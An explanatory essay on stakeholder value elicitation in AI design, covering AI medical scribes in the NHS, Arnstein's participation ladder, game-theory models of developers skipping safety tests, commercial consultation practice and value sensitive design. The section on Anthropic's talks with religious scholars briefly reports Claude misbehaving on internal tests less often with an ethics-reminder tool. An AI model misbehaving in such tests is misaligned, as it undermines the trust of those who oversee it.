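# Eliciting stakeholders' values in AI design and coordinating developers, policymakers and users

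## What stakeholder value elicitation is and why coordination is hard

Stakeholder value elicitation is the practice of finding out what people think is important in how an AI system works, so that those who design and govern the system can act on the answers. A stakeholder is any person or group that builds, governs, uses or is affected by the system. The methods come from several older fields, and participatory design is one of the main ones. *Participatory AI?* (Young, 2025) describes how it began in the Scandinavian labour movements of the 1970s to give workers more power and has since drifted towards improving products.

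Knowing what each group wants will not necessarily help the groups cooperate. People can all say they value privacy, for example, but want different products. Even when they agree on a product, they may not build it.

### An AI scribe and four groups

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that twenty-seven AI scribes were in use across the health service in England.

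Doctors, as users, want less typing. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 80% of those who used an AI scribe said they spent less time on documentation. The developer wants satisfied doctors, but it can also use the recordings to improve its product. In a study of a scribe at a New York medical centre, *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025), one physician recalled the product team explaining that it would keep data for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the technology. The policy analyst Nicole Alvarez noted in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) that agreements between health systems and vendors vary widely on whether vendors may train models on what they record.

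Patients have to talk in front of the scribe, although they don't operate it. Of the 103 patients whom Lawrence and colleagues surveyed, 77 were comfortable with their physician using the scribe and 61 did not want the vendor to have their data, so at least 35 held both views.

Regulators want something different. The rules for England are in NHS England's guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. A working group that included the national data protection regulator reviewed it. Clinicians must tell patients about the scribe at the start of the session, respect a refusal and check every note. Health organisations should also make sure that the supplier does not use patient data beyond the patient's care, which is nearly the opposite of what the New York product team had in mind.

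Value sensitive design, a method for building stakeholders' values into technical choices, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without interacting with it. With an AI scribe that writes medical records, the doctor is a direct stakeholder and the patient is a borderline case. If the patient mentions a sister's illness, the sister is clearly an indirect stakeholder, because the scribe may include her information in the patient's record. NHS England leaves it to the clinician to notice and remove that information.

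### Values, norms and design requirements

A value is something people consider important in how a system works, such as privacy or accuracy. A norm is a rule for action that expresses a value in a particular setting. A design requirement is a specific, checkable property the system must have to satisfy a norm.

Hardly anyone in the scribe case disputes that patients should have a say over the recording of their own consultations, but people disagree about the norm. NHS England holds that clinicians who use a scribe for a patient's own care need not ask for explicit consent. They inform the patient, and a patient who does not object has agreed. YouGov polled 4,039 adults for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. *Patients voice concern over GP AI transcription tools* (Pickover, 2026) reports that 81%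 of those polled wanted health professionals to seek explicit consent.

These norms lead to different products. Under NHS England's norm, the scribe may start as soon as the clinician has mentioned it, if it can stop processing when someone objects. Under the public's norm, it would have to stay off until the clinician had logged the patient's consent. An engineer can test for either property, but not for "respect for patients". In April 2026, patients in California filed a proposed class action alleging that two health systems had recorded consultations with a scribe without asking, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*.

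Requirements can also conflict. Stanciuc described a patient who was wrongly told of demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because a scribe had dropped the first word of "null demyelination". A recording would help to trace such an error, but NHS England allows organisations to delete it once the clinician has signed off the summary, unless they need it to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Deleting the recording early protects the patient's privacy but makes it harder to check the summary's accuracy. This is a value conflict, in which a design cannot fully satisfy two values, or two groups' interpretations of one value, at the same time.

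### Why the answers depend on the asking

Researchers elicit values by asking people, watching them or reading what they write. Lawrence and colleagues used all three methods: they surveyed patients, shadowed and interviewed 18 clinicians, and read documents from vendors and health care organisations.

Guessing what stakeholders value is a poor substitute for asking them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises research on AI in welfare decisions, in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for judging realistically.

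Asking people is also difficult because their answers depend on what they know. When Lawrence and colleagues gave patients a brief description of the scribe, 84 of the 103 consented. When a longer text described the AI features, the data storage and the companies involved, 57 did. A hospital that used the short text could therefore truthfully report that four in five patients agreed. The patients all spoke English, most had been to college, and they came from a single health system, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the drop is harder to dismiss.

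*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) had described much the same thing in American anti-poverty programmes. Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the US housing department, was tired of surveys that kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the women had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein thought playgrounds might not have ranked so high if the women had known that a free prepaid health insurance plan was possible.

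### From being told to holding a veto

Consultation means asking stakeholders for their views while someone else makes the decision. Decision power is the ability to settle or block a choice. Arnstein objected that officials could ask for opinions and then carry on as before. She ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder by how much power each gave citizens over the outcome.

| Rung | What citizens can do | Arnstein's grouping |
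|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Sit on a rubber-stamp committee whose support officials want | Non-participation |
| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to correct their own attitudes | Non-participation |
| 3. Informing | Hear about plans, usually with no channel for a reply | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will heed them | Tokenism |
| 5. Placation | Advise, often from a few seats, while officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
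| 6. Partnership | Share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the seats, or a veto, on a particular plan | Citizen power |
| 8. Citizen control | Run a programme or institution themselves | Citizen power |

She took her examples from three federal social programmes: urban renewal, anti-poverty and Model Cities, which paid cities to plan the revival of run-down neighbourhoods. Under Model Cities, officials in New Haven called a large meeting about their grant proposal and asked for a show of hands on questions such as who favoured a health clinic. Residents responded by demanding control, and won a neighbourhood corporation that held eleven of the twenty-one seats on the programme's board and $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant. Philadelphia's residents had only five of eleven seats, but no plan could go to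 the city council until they had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences. They could therefore block a plan without holding a majority, although the council could still reject any plan it received.

Consultation can be enough when planners do not know what residents need, as one of Arnstein's own examples shows. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions. Consultation is seldom enough when those in charge already know what people want and would lose by providing it. Of the first seventy-five Model Cities, only about fifteen came to share significant power with citizens, and all but one of those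 did so because citizens angrily demanded it.

Asking how much influence stakeholders have over "the system" is too coarse, because patients' influence over the AI scribe varies from one decision to the next. Under NHS England's rules, a clinician cannot use the scribe in an appointment if the patient refuses, though refusing can be hard in person. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one of the New York physicians asked. Patients have no such veto over which product is chosen, and NHS England does not include them among the people it suggests involving in that choice. On national policy, they have been consulted. In June, participants in a public dialogue wanted notice, a way to opt out and national oversight, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026). At the end of August, Stanciuc wrote that England still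 had no such oversight, though the medicines regulator had published guidance by then.

*To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay drawing on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, warns that even highly participatory processes often end when the system launches and control returns to whoever built or commissioned it.

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, adapted Arnstein's idea to AI with a shorter scale, in which designers consult stakeholders, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the process. None of the 80 research projects they reviewed let stakeholders rule out AI as the solution. This is partly because a search for AI projects would probably miss any that had dropped AI. Still, stakeholders who can shape the interface but cannot reject the system have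 limited power over it.

A higher position on either scale is not necessarily better. Delgado and colleagues do not assume that every project should hand ownership to its stakeholders. Arnstein listed common objections to community control, including higher cost and lower efficiency, and said they should not be taken lightly. She also acknowledged that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a uniform group.

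### Two developers and a safety test

Unequal power explains why one group can ignore another, but groups with equal power can also fail to achieve a goal they share. A small example from game theory helps show why.

Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to run costly safety tests before a release. The numbers show how well each developer does overall, with A's first.

| | B tests | B skips |
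|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A skips | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to test, A gets 4 by testing and 3 by skipping, so A tests. If A expects B to skip, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping, so A skips. B has the same payoffs. There are then two stable outcomes, where neither developer gains by changing course alone. Either both test or both skip. Both developers prefer the outcome where both test, but they can still get stuck skipping because each doubts that the other will test.

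Let p be the probability A assigns to B testing. A's expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p if it tests and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p if it skips. Testing is better when 1 + 3p > 2 + p, which means p is above one half. So each developer needs only to think the other is more likely than not to test. This is a coordination problem because all parties gain by acting together, but each will do so only if it expects the others to.

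A promise alone may not provide this assurance. A developer that secretly plans to skip testing still does better if its rival tests (3 rather than 2), so it also has a reason to promise. A published test report or an outside inspection is harder to fake. But once each developer believes the other will test, neither has a reason to skip testing.

If the 4 and the 3 are swapped, a developer who skips testing while the other tests gets 4, and developers who both test get 3 each. The payoffs might look like this if the first product on the market takes most of the customers.

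| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. When A believes B will test with probability p, A therefore expects 1 + 2p from testing and 2 + 2p from skipping, so skipping is better by 1 whatever A believes. Even if B proved it was going to test, A would still skip. B reasons the same way, so both skip and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by testing. This is an incentive conflict, in which a party gains by defecting even when the others cooperate. Game theorists call it the prisoner's dilemma, and they call the coordination problem the stag hunt or assurance game.

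In both tables, the developers prefer everyone testing to everyone skipping. A survey on this question would find complete agreement in both situations, so it could not distinguish them. The same is true of scribe vendors who all say that nobody should train on patients' recordings. Credible commitments could solve the problem if each vendor would hold back provided the others did, but not if each would gain most by being the only one to train.

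Changing the payoffs does help in an incentive conflict. If any developer that skips testing loses 1.5 from its payoff, skipping brings 2.5 against a rival that tests and 0.5 against one that skips. Testing still brings 3 and 1 in those cases, so both developers test. The loss might come from a fine, lost customers, or conscience, if the people in charge care enough about the harm an untested product could do. Fuller models also include users, who decide whether to trust the product, and regulators, who decide whether to enforce the rules.

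Evidence about stakeholders' values therefore has to show whether the groups share values precise enough to guide design. A poll in which everybody favours privacy cannot establish this, but agreement on when an AI scribe may start recording would be strong evidence for it. The evidence also has to show whether sharing those values changes behaviour, such as by leading a developer to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, either because it now expects its rivals to test as well or because skipping the test now has worse consequences for it.

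## Who is identified as a stakeholder and who is consulted

A developer has to decide who its stakeholders are before it can ask what they value. Management theorists worked on this problem first. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) traces the term to R. Edward Freeman, who brought it into the study of organisations in 1984, and gives a wide and a narrow definition. The wide definition includes everyone who can affect what a company sets out to do or who feels the effects. The narrow one includes only the people without whose support the company would not exist. A hospital that buys an AI scribe is a stakeholder under both definitions, but a patient's sister whose illness ends up in the patient's record is a stakeholder only under the wide one.

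### Ranking by power, legitimacy and urgency

The division into direct and indirect stakeholders starts from the wide definition and sorts people by their role. A team can list the direct stakeholders by asking who will operate the system or read its output. The list of indirect stakeholders has no obvious limit. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder when an AI system is open to the public. No team can interview everyone, so teams have to prioritize some groups over others.

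Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed the best-known ranking of stakeholders in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997). They argued that managers pay more attention to a group when they think it has more of three attributes. A group has power if it can get the company to do something it would not otherwise do. It has legitimacy if people generally regard its claim as proper. Its claim is urgent if it is important to the group and cannot wait.

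Hospital managers who are about to renew a scribe contract have power over the supplier and a legitimate, urgent claim. A patient with a false diagnosis in the record also has a legitimate and urgent claim, but little power over the supplier. Mitchell, Agle and Wood called such stakeholders dependent, because they need someone more powerful to take up their cause. The patient's sister has a legitimate claim too, but she probably doesn't know about the record, so she cannot press her claim and no manager will see it as urgent.

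Mitchell, Agle and Wood were mainly explaining whom managers notice. If a team uses their ranking to choose whom to consult, it will tend to leave out people who are badly affected but have no power, even if the team is fair-minded. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the example of predictive policing, where the software learns from biased arrest records and the communities it affects most have the least access to ways of correcting it.

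Power matters when planning a consultation because a group that can block a system may well do so if nobody has talked to it. But a team could rank groups by how badly the system might harm them, and consider power only to identify which groups need help to be heard. Ajmani and colleagues cite design researchers who hold that vulnerable and marginalised groups must always be among the key stakeholders.

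### People without a contract

Ajmani and colleagues studied secondary stakeholders, whom they define as people who influence an AI system but have no direct contract with it. A developer can easily overlook these people because it has no formal relationship with them. This category depends on contracts, whereas the distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders depends on use. They interviewed 12 people: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers.

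In their account, meaningful participation requires information, then consent, then agency, or some capacity to shape the outcome. Consent means little without information, and people who agree to take part may still have no influence.

Their interviewees met obstacles at every stage. Fiona (the names are pseudonyms) was a paid content moderator who did not realise her work was training an AI system. Her recruiters had said the job might be slightly challenging, but it involved gruesome videos of the war in her home country. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew that AI developers were using her online community's data, but she could withhold hers only by leaving the community. Katie labelled data on mTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. She said most workers there click past long consent forms because "time is money". She stopped tagging photographs of border crossings when she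 realised what the task might be for.

The people who build systems also struggle to get consent at scale. Maddie, a researcher at a non-profit, believes in individual consent but could not get it from everyone whose writing was in her datasets. Instead, she publishes articles to inform these people, but she cannot know whether they read them. Employers can more easily let workers refuse when they know who those workers are. Falen, who annotates therapy sessions for a mental health company, can turn down a session that is too distressing and receive another.

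Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' Slack groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, so their interviewees probably knew more about AI than most people whose data it uses. Interviews with twelve such people cannot show how common these experiences are. But if a moderator who is also a researcher cannot withdraw her data, her less informed colleagues cannot either.

### Finding people to ask

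Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, use the term "participation brokers" for the people who arrange a team's access to the stakeholder groups it has chosen. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied how brokers recruit, using documents from 37 projects and interviews with five AI researchers.

Researchers usually contacted stakeholders first, most often through an organisation such as a charity or an advocacy group. They tended to recruit people who would use the system's output to make decisions, or people who created or labelled its data. Some projects left out groups that were harder to engage and less directly connected to the system. For example, one project built a tool for healthcare workers without recruiting patients.

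Partner organisations know the community, can handle the logistics, and may have more of people's trust than a university that has treated their neighbourhood badly. All five interviewees also relied heavily on personal networks. The alternative, cold calling, often fails. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a single collaboration. Another interviewee still made cold calls, because staying with known contacts meant "talking to the same people with the same interests".

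Recruiting through partner organisations also limits who is consulted. Non-profits have their own priorities, and some have no staff to spare. People whom no organisation represents are hard to reach this way, so this approach can leave out people with little power, just as ranking stakeholders by power can.

Money and time further limit who is consulted. Researchers have to pay participants and the partner's staff, and they said that funders were less willing to support such work than defence projects. One interviewee left out a whole group because the ethics approvals and other logistics could have added years to the study, but regretted it and thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That is right if the aim is to find problems, because a single person can point out an error, but such a sample is riskier to use for reporting what the group as a whole wants.

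Good recruitment did not guarantee that anyone used the result. Three of the five interviewees said that non-profit partners were no longer using the algorithms built for them, though some partners benefited in other ways, such as funding or better data collection. Kim and colleagues interviewed only researchers they already knew of, so the partners' own accounts are missing.

### What commercial teams do

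Most commercial AI projects, unlike academic ones, do not set out to be participatory. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared companies' practice with the aims of official guidance. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including UNESCO, the OECD and Amnesty International, and sorted the reasons for involving stakeholders into five expected benefits. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one system that each had worked on, interviewed ten of them, and estimated how much current practice could contribute to each benefit.

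| Expected benefit | Organisations naming it, of 29 | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting decision power towards affected people | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which people will use the system | 26 | Medium, with limited scope |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, with limited scope |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, with limited scope |

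The practitioners' motives explain much of this. When asked why they involved stakeholders, 58% chose understanding their needs, 52% understanding their concerns, 48% making the system easier to use and 41% meeting customers' expectations. Only 14% chose increasing public trust, and 11% chose giving agency to the people the system affects. Legal requirements motivated 28%, who ranked them second in importance.

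Teams mostly talked to people who mattered to sales or compliance. End users took part in 58% of cases and outside domain experts in 23%. Practitioners said the system affected the general public in 28% of cases, but only 4% of practitioners involved the public. They said it affected people who do not use it in 32% of cases, and 11% of practitioners involved those people.

Of the 130 practitioners sampled, about 36 thought their system affected the public and about five involved it. Even if all five were among the 36, roughly 31 left out a group they thought their system affected. By the same reasoning, at least 28 of the roughly 42 who thought their system affected non-users left them out. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. The test could easily have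 missed a real difference because so few practitioners involved the public, but the counts alone show that many practitioners left out groups they thought their system affected.

Outside stakeholders were also involved late. The most common methods used with them were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which are possible only once there is something to test. Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement took place in the later stages. None had worked out the system's objective together with its intended users or with affected non-users. Nearly all said that their own management or a customer's had set the objective, and only three consulted outside stakeholders to check whether it was worth pursuing.

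Consulting stakeholders earlier could produce unwelcome answers. Eight interviewees thought that what stakeholders said might conflict with their own company's commercial interests, and seven thought it might conflict with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee, who had found significant risks to a vulnerable group, said management would do something "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers". He also described pressure to get the answers that management wanted.

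Most of the respondents were men, 84% lived in Europe and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Kallina and colleagues also advertised the survey as being about stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who cared about it, so ordinary practice may be worse than respondents reported.

They see the law as the most promising way to get companies to consult, because companies already do so when compliance depends on it. They suggest a compulsory impact assessment at the start of a project, in which the developer would have to report how it had agreed the system's objective with affected communities. This would change the developer's incentives without requiring it to change its values.

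*Going public* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) drew on interviews with nine practitioners involved in public participation at large commercial AI labs and three outside experts. The labs used participation only occasionally and had no consistent standards for it. Practitioners described obstacles such as high costs, incentives that clashed with management's, separation from the product teams and commercial secrecy.

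General-purpose models have made consultation harder because they have no clear use. The developer of an AI scribe can find some patients to consult, but the developer of the underlying language model may not know that the model affects patients.

### Eighty papers and 131 projects

In an older review, from 2023, Delgado and colleagues found that project leads picked the participants in 74 of 80 projects. In 47 projects, the leads often relied on assumptions about people's backgrounds, and one practitioner described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Only six projects used established relationships with a community to help decide who should take part.

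In 68 of the 80 projects, researchers drew out people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those did so only once. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, for example by commenting on which features it used or how certain it had to be before flagging a case. The 12 researchers and practitioners whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed often wanted to do more, but lacked time, money or their organisations' backing.

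A newer collection looks much more encouraging. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) is an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects that records the stages at which stakeholders took part, counting a project once for each stage. Stakeholders helped formulate the problem in 85 projects, took part in governance in 72 and took part in evaluation in 57. Far fewer projects involved them in building the model.

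| Collection | How a project got in | Stakeholders involved in the purpose or problem | Stakeholders involved in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado and colleagues, 80 papers | A research paper described participatory work on the design of an AI system | 8 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Mushkani, 131 projects | Public documents showed a way for stakeholders to influence decisions | 85 (65%) | 9 in development (7%), 16 in training (12%) |

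The 10% and 65% figures come from samples selected in different ways, so the difference between them shouldn't be read as three years of progress. Delgado and colleagues included papers regardless of how much their participants could change. Mushkani excluded projects that tested a system on users without giving them any influence over decisions, which would rule out many of the projects Delgado and colleagues found. The atlas also concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects, and 39 of its entries are community-led. Kallina and colleagues surveyed commercial practitioners, and few of their systems would qualify for the atlas.

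Mushkani warns that the atlas is not a census. Much of the search used English and German sources, and four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya) account for 71 of the 131 projects. A project with a communications officer or a legal duty to publish is easier to find than an equally important one that a local group runs informally. Mushkani also marked 24 entries as needing review. An entry under problem formulation shows that stakeholders took part at that stage, but not how much they decided.

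The two collections show nearly the same result for model building, although their categories are not identical. Stakeholders rarely helped build the model, even in an atlas that selected for stakeholder influence. When affected people do help decide what a system is for, developers usually turn that decision into a working model without them.

### Anthropic's talks with religious and cultural groups

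Choosing stakeholders is hardest for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use for different things. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began by consulting people who study how good character forms. Its May statement, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), reports talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. OpenAI has surveyed the public about how its models should behave. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) describes a round table that both companies attended with religious groups.

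Anthropic chose the religious thinkers it consulted partly through personal networks. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes a meeting with about 15 of them in late March. One had received an email, and another came through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. The early meetings were with Christian thinkers, and a meeting in late April added Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. In Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an anthropologist warned that this kind of consultation can favour some traditions and distort others.

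Outsiders can check little of what was said when Anthropic met with religious scholars. The company gave the scholars nondisclosure agreements and demanded that key aspects of many conversations remain confidential, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026).

Anthropic says it hopes the talks "might inform" the values it trains Claude to have, the behaviours it tests for, and Claude's constitution, which describes Claude's intended values and behaviour. The company had already asked people from different fields and traditions for feedback while writing the constitution, which it published in January. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who attended one of the March sessions, told Scientific American that participants were left with the question of "what do we do with this information now that we have it".

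The May statement documents one result. In a session on neuroscience and character, scholars repeatedly discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Anthropic reported that Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests when the tool was built into its decision process. The company published no figures and had not yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing to reflect.

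In this case a conversation led to an experiment, and few of the commercial practitioners whom Kallina and colleagues interviewed could have described a similar case. But the scholars' idea was about how to make Claude keep to its values. Anthropic still chose those values, and the statement does not identify any passage of the constitution that changed because of the talks.

Scholars are a sensible group to ask about how character forms. They have a weaker claim to settle which values a chatbot should have, since they do not represent its users and have no vote. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) makes a broader objection to Anthropic's constitution in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Abiri grants that Anthropic has been open about its reasoning, but argues that publishing a document does not make a company accountable to the people the document affects.

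### Participation-washing and the case for limited consultation

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which a developer appears to involve people but gives them no real influence. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and argue that participation can exploit the people who take part.

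The strongest version of the argument is that such a consultation can leave people worse off than no consultation. A company fixes a product's purpose and then invites people to comment. They contribute time and knowledge, often for little or no pay, and the company keeps the improvements. It can then cite the consultation when anyone objects to the product, including participants who objected at the time. Regulators and journalists may look less closely because the affected people appear to have had their say. Operating at scale makes these problems worse. Sloane and colleagues argue that consultation has to fit its context, whereas companies want methods and products they can reuse anywhere.

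This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Green told Scientific American that Anthropic's talks seemed sincere and were not "ethics washing", and that religious thinkers would quickly have spotted a pretence. In the same article, the Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz questioned whether it makes sense to judge executives' sincerity, and suggested looking at companies' actions and incentives. Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah partly conceded this at the Vatican in May, saying that every frontier lab's incentives, including Anthropic's, can conflict with doing the right thing.

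People with no power over a decision can still know something the developer does not. A usability test comes too late to change what an AI medical scribe is for, but a doctor who tries the scribe may notice that it drops the word "null". Kallina and colleagues cite research on machine learning in clinics that traced most problems to a poor fit with clinicians' needs and existing workflows. Clinicians can point out such problems without sitting on the board. Ajmani and colleagues cite a study in which involving parents in the design of child-welfare algorithms gave a fuller understanding of the algorithms' possible failings. They also interviewed a developer of farming tools who asked farmers what they needed, built a model, and used their feedback to improve it before release.

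This is also why Kallina and colleagues rated current practice "medium" for anticipating risks but "very low" for shifting power. The reply is therefore a good defence of limited consultation as a way of finding faults, but only faults that the people consulted can see; a doctor testing the scribe, for example, may never think of the patient's sister.

Finding a fault also does not mean that anyone will fix it. The practitioner who reported risks to a vulnerable group did what a consultation is supposed to do, but management's interest depended on the publicity. As in the cities Arnstein described, consulting people is seldom enough when those in charge would lose by acting on what they hear.

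Better records would help outsiders tell whether a consultation was useful or just for show. Sloane and colleagues call for a database of participation failures. Mushkani proposes that every project record state which decisions the participants influenced and how their input reached those decisions. Anthropic's account of the reminder tool comes close to that standard, but the company has published nothing comparable about what effect the talks had on Claude's constitution.

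## How value sensitive design turns values into requirements

After consulting stakeholders, a team has to turn what they said into something engineers can build. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington have been developing value sensitive design for this purpose since the 1990s. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning use "value" broadly enough to include morning tea, but concentrate on values with moral weight, such as privacy, autonomy and freedom from bias.

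### Three kinds of investigation

The method combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and a team moves back and forth between them.

A team does most of a conceptual investigation at a desk. It lists the direct and indirect stakeholders, how the system could help or harm them, and which values are at stake. It then defines each value precisely enough to check a design against it.

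In an empirical investigation, the team can use any method from social science to find out how stakeholders understand a value, which value they put first when two compete, and whether they act as they say they do. The team can use the results to correct the list and the definitions, and later to check whether a design works for the people it affects.

A technical investigation examines the technology itself. For example, blurring the picture on an office video link protects workers' privacy but gives their colleagues less information about who is in. The team either analyses how an existing system supports one value at the expense of another, or designs a new system to support the values the team has identified.

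An early project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, used all three. Surveys from 2000 had found that 88% of users wanted sites to get their consent before collecting personal information. Of the sites that collected it, 59% neither told users nor asked for their consent. The researchers drew on the literature on research ethics to divide informed consent into five criteria. The user must receive accurate information about likely benefits and harms, understand it, be competent to decide, be free from pressure, and have a clear chance to accept or decline.

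They then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer releases against these criteria. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default and did not explain what harm a particular cookie might do. So the researchers modified the Mozilla browser. They added a sidebar that listed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red, and users could click on a cookie for information and controls. User tests led them to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests may start to accept or decline without thinking. A team that had fixed its definition of consent at the outset could have built a browser that met all five criteria but interrupted people so often that they ignored it.

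Conceptual work can also change whom a team consults. In another project, researchers put large screens in windowless offices showing a live view of the plaza outside. They had planned to study the office workers, but realised that people crossing the plaza were on camera without knowing it. They surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, a difference the researchers could not have found by asking only the office workers. Few of the commercial teams that Kallina and colleagues surveyed took this step.

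### From transparency to a refusal letter

Van de Poel (2013), in *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, set out the value hierarchy, a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide on loan applications, and everyone it consults wants the model to be transparent. One norm that expresses the value in this setting is that a refused applicant can learn why. Two requirements could follow from it:

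- Each refusal letter names the three facts about the applicant that lowered the score most, according to the model's own calculation.
- For a year after each refusal, the bank keeps the applicant's data and the version of the model it used, so that staff can reproduce the decision if the applicant questions it.

An auditor can test both by drawing a hundred refusals at random, comparing the letters with the calculations and running the decisions again.

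Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for human rights in AI*, stress that these steps are not deductions, so nobody can derive a letter from the concept of transparency. Each lower element is there "for the sake of" the one above it, a relation that can take several forms. The letter is a means of telling applicants why the bank refused them, while the stored data only enables someone to explain the decision later. The hierarchy sets out both links, so people who dispute either one can see exactly what they are disputing.

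A letter can also pass the audit without being useful to the applicant. "Insufficient length of revolving credit history" may be accurate, but many people would not know what to do about it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven want the people who would contest a decision to help decide what counts as an understandable justification. The bank would therefore show draft letters to refused applicants and ask what they think they would have to change.

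Designers can also work up the hierarchy, from a requirement to the value behind it. Suppose the bank's specification already forbids the model to use postcodes, and a new engineer asks what the rule is for. A colleague might answer that postcodes can stand in for ethnicity. The norm is then that the bank does not refuse people because of their ethnic group, and the value is freedom from bias. Another colleague might remember that the bank wanted to hold less information about where people live, in which case the value is privacy. To prevent bias, the bank should look for other stand-ins for ethnicity and may need to collect data on ethnicity to test for them, whereas to protect privacy it should avoid collecting that data.

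Interviewers can move up the hierarchy in a similar way by asking "Why?" Friedman and colleagues imagine an older person who dislikes a home monitoring system. When asked why, she says her family may know that she has visitors, but not who they are. Designers learn from her answer that the system could report a visit as long as it did not identify the visitor, which they would not have learned if she had only ticked "privacy" on a questionnaire.

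### One value, several products

Refused loan applicants and the bank's risk managers may both want transparency and agree that applicants should learn why they were refused, but still disagree about what the refusal letter should say. Applicants want it to state the exact limit, for example that repayments would take 43% of their income and the bank allows 40%. The risk managers want it to name the factor but not the limit, because some applicants would adjust the income they report to get under it.

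Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes four ways stakeholders can disagree. They may dispute whether a value is relevant, how important it is compared with others, what it means, or what it requires in a given case. The bank's dispute is about what transparency requires.

Disagreements about what a value means can matter just as much. In Van de Poel's example, the design of a health app depends on which of three meanings of privacy its developers adopt.

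| What privacy means | What the health app needs |
|---|---|
| Secrecy: others do not know the information | Collect as little personal data as possible, store it anonymously if possible and delete it after some time |
| Control: people decide who gets which information and for what purpose | An interface where users make and revise these choices, and a database that keeps track of them |
| Contextual integrity: information flows only where people find it fitting, such as to their doctor but not their employer | Rules about fitting flows, agreed beforehand and built into the app |

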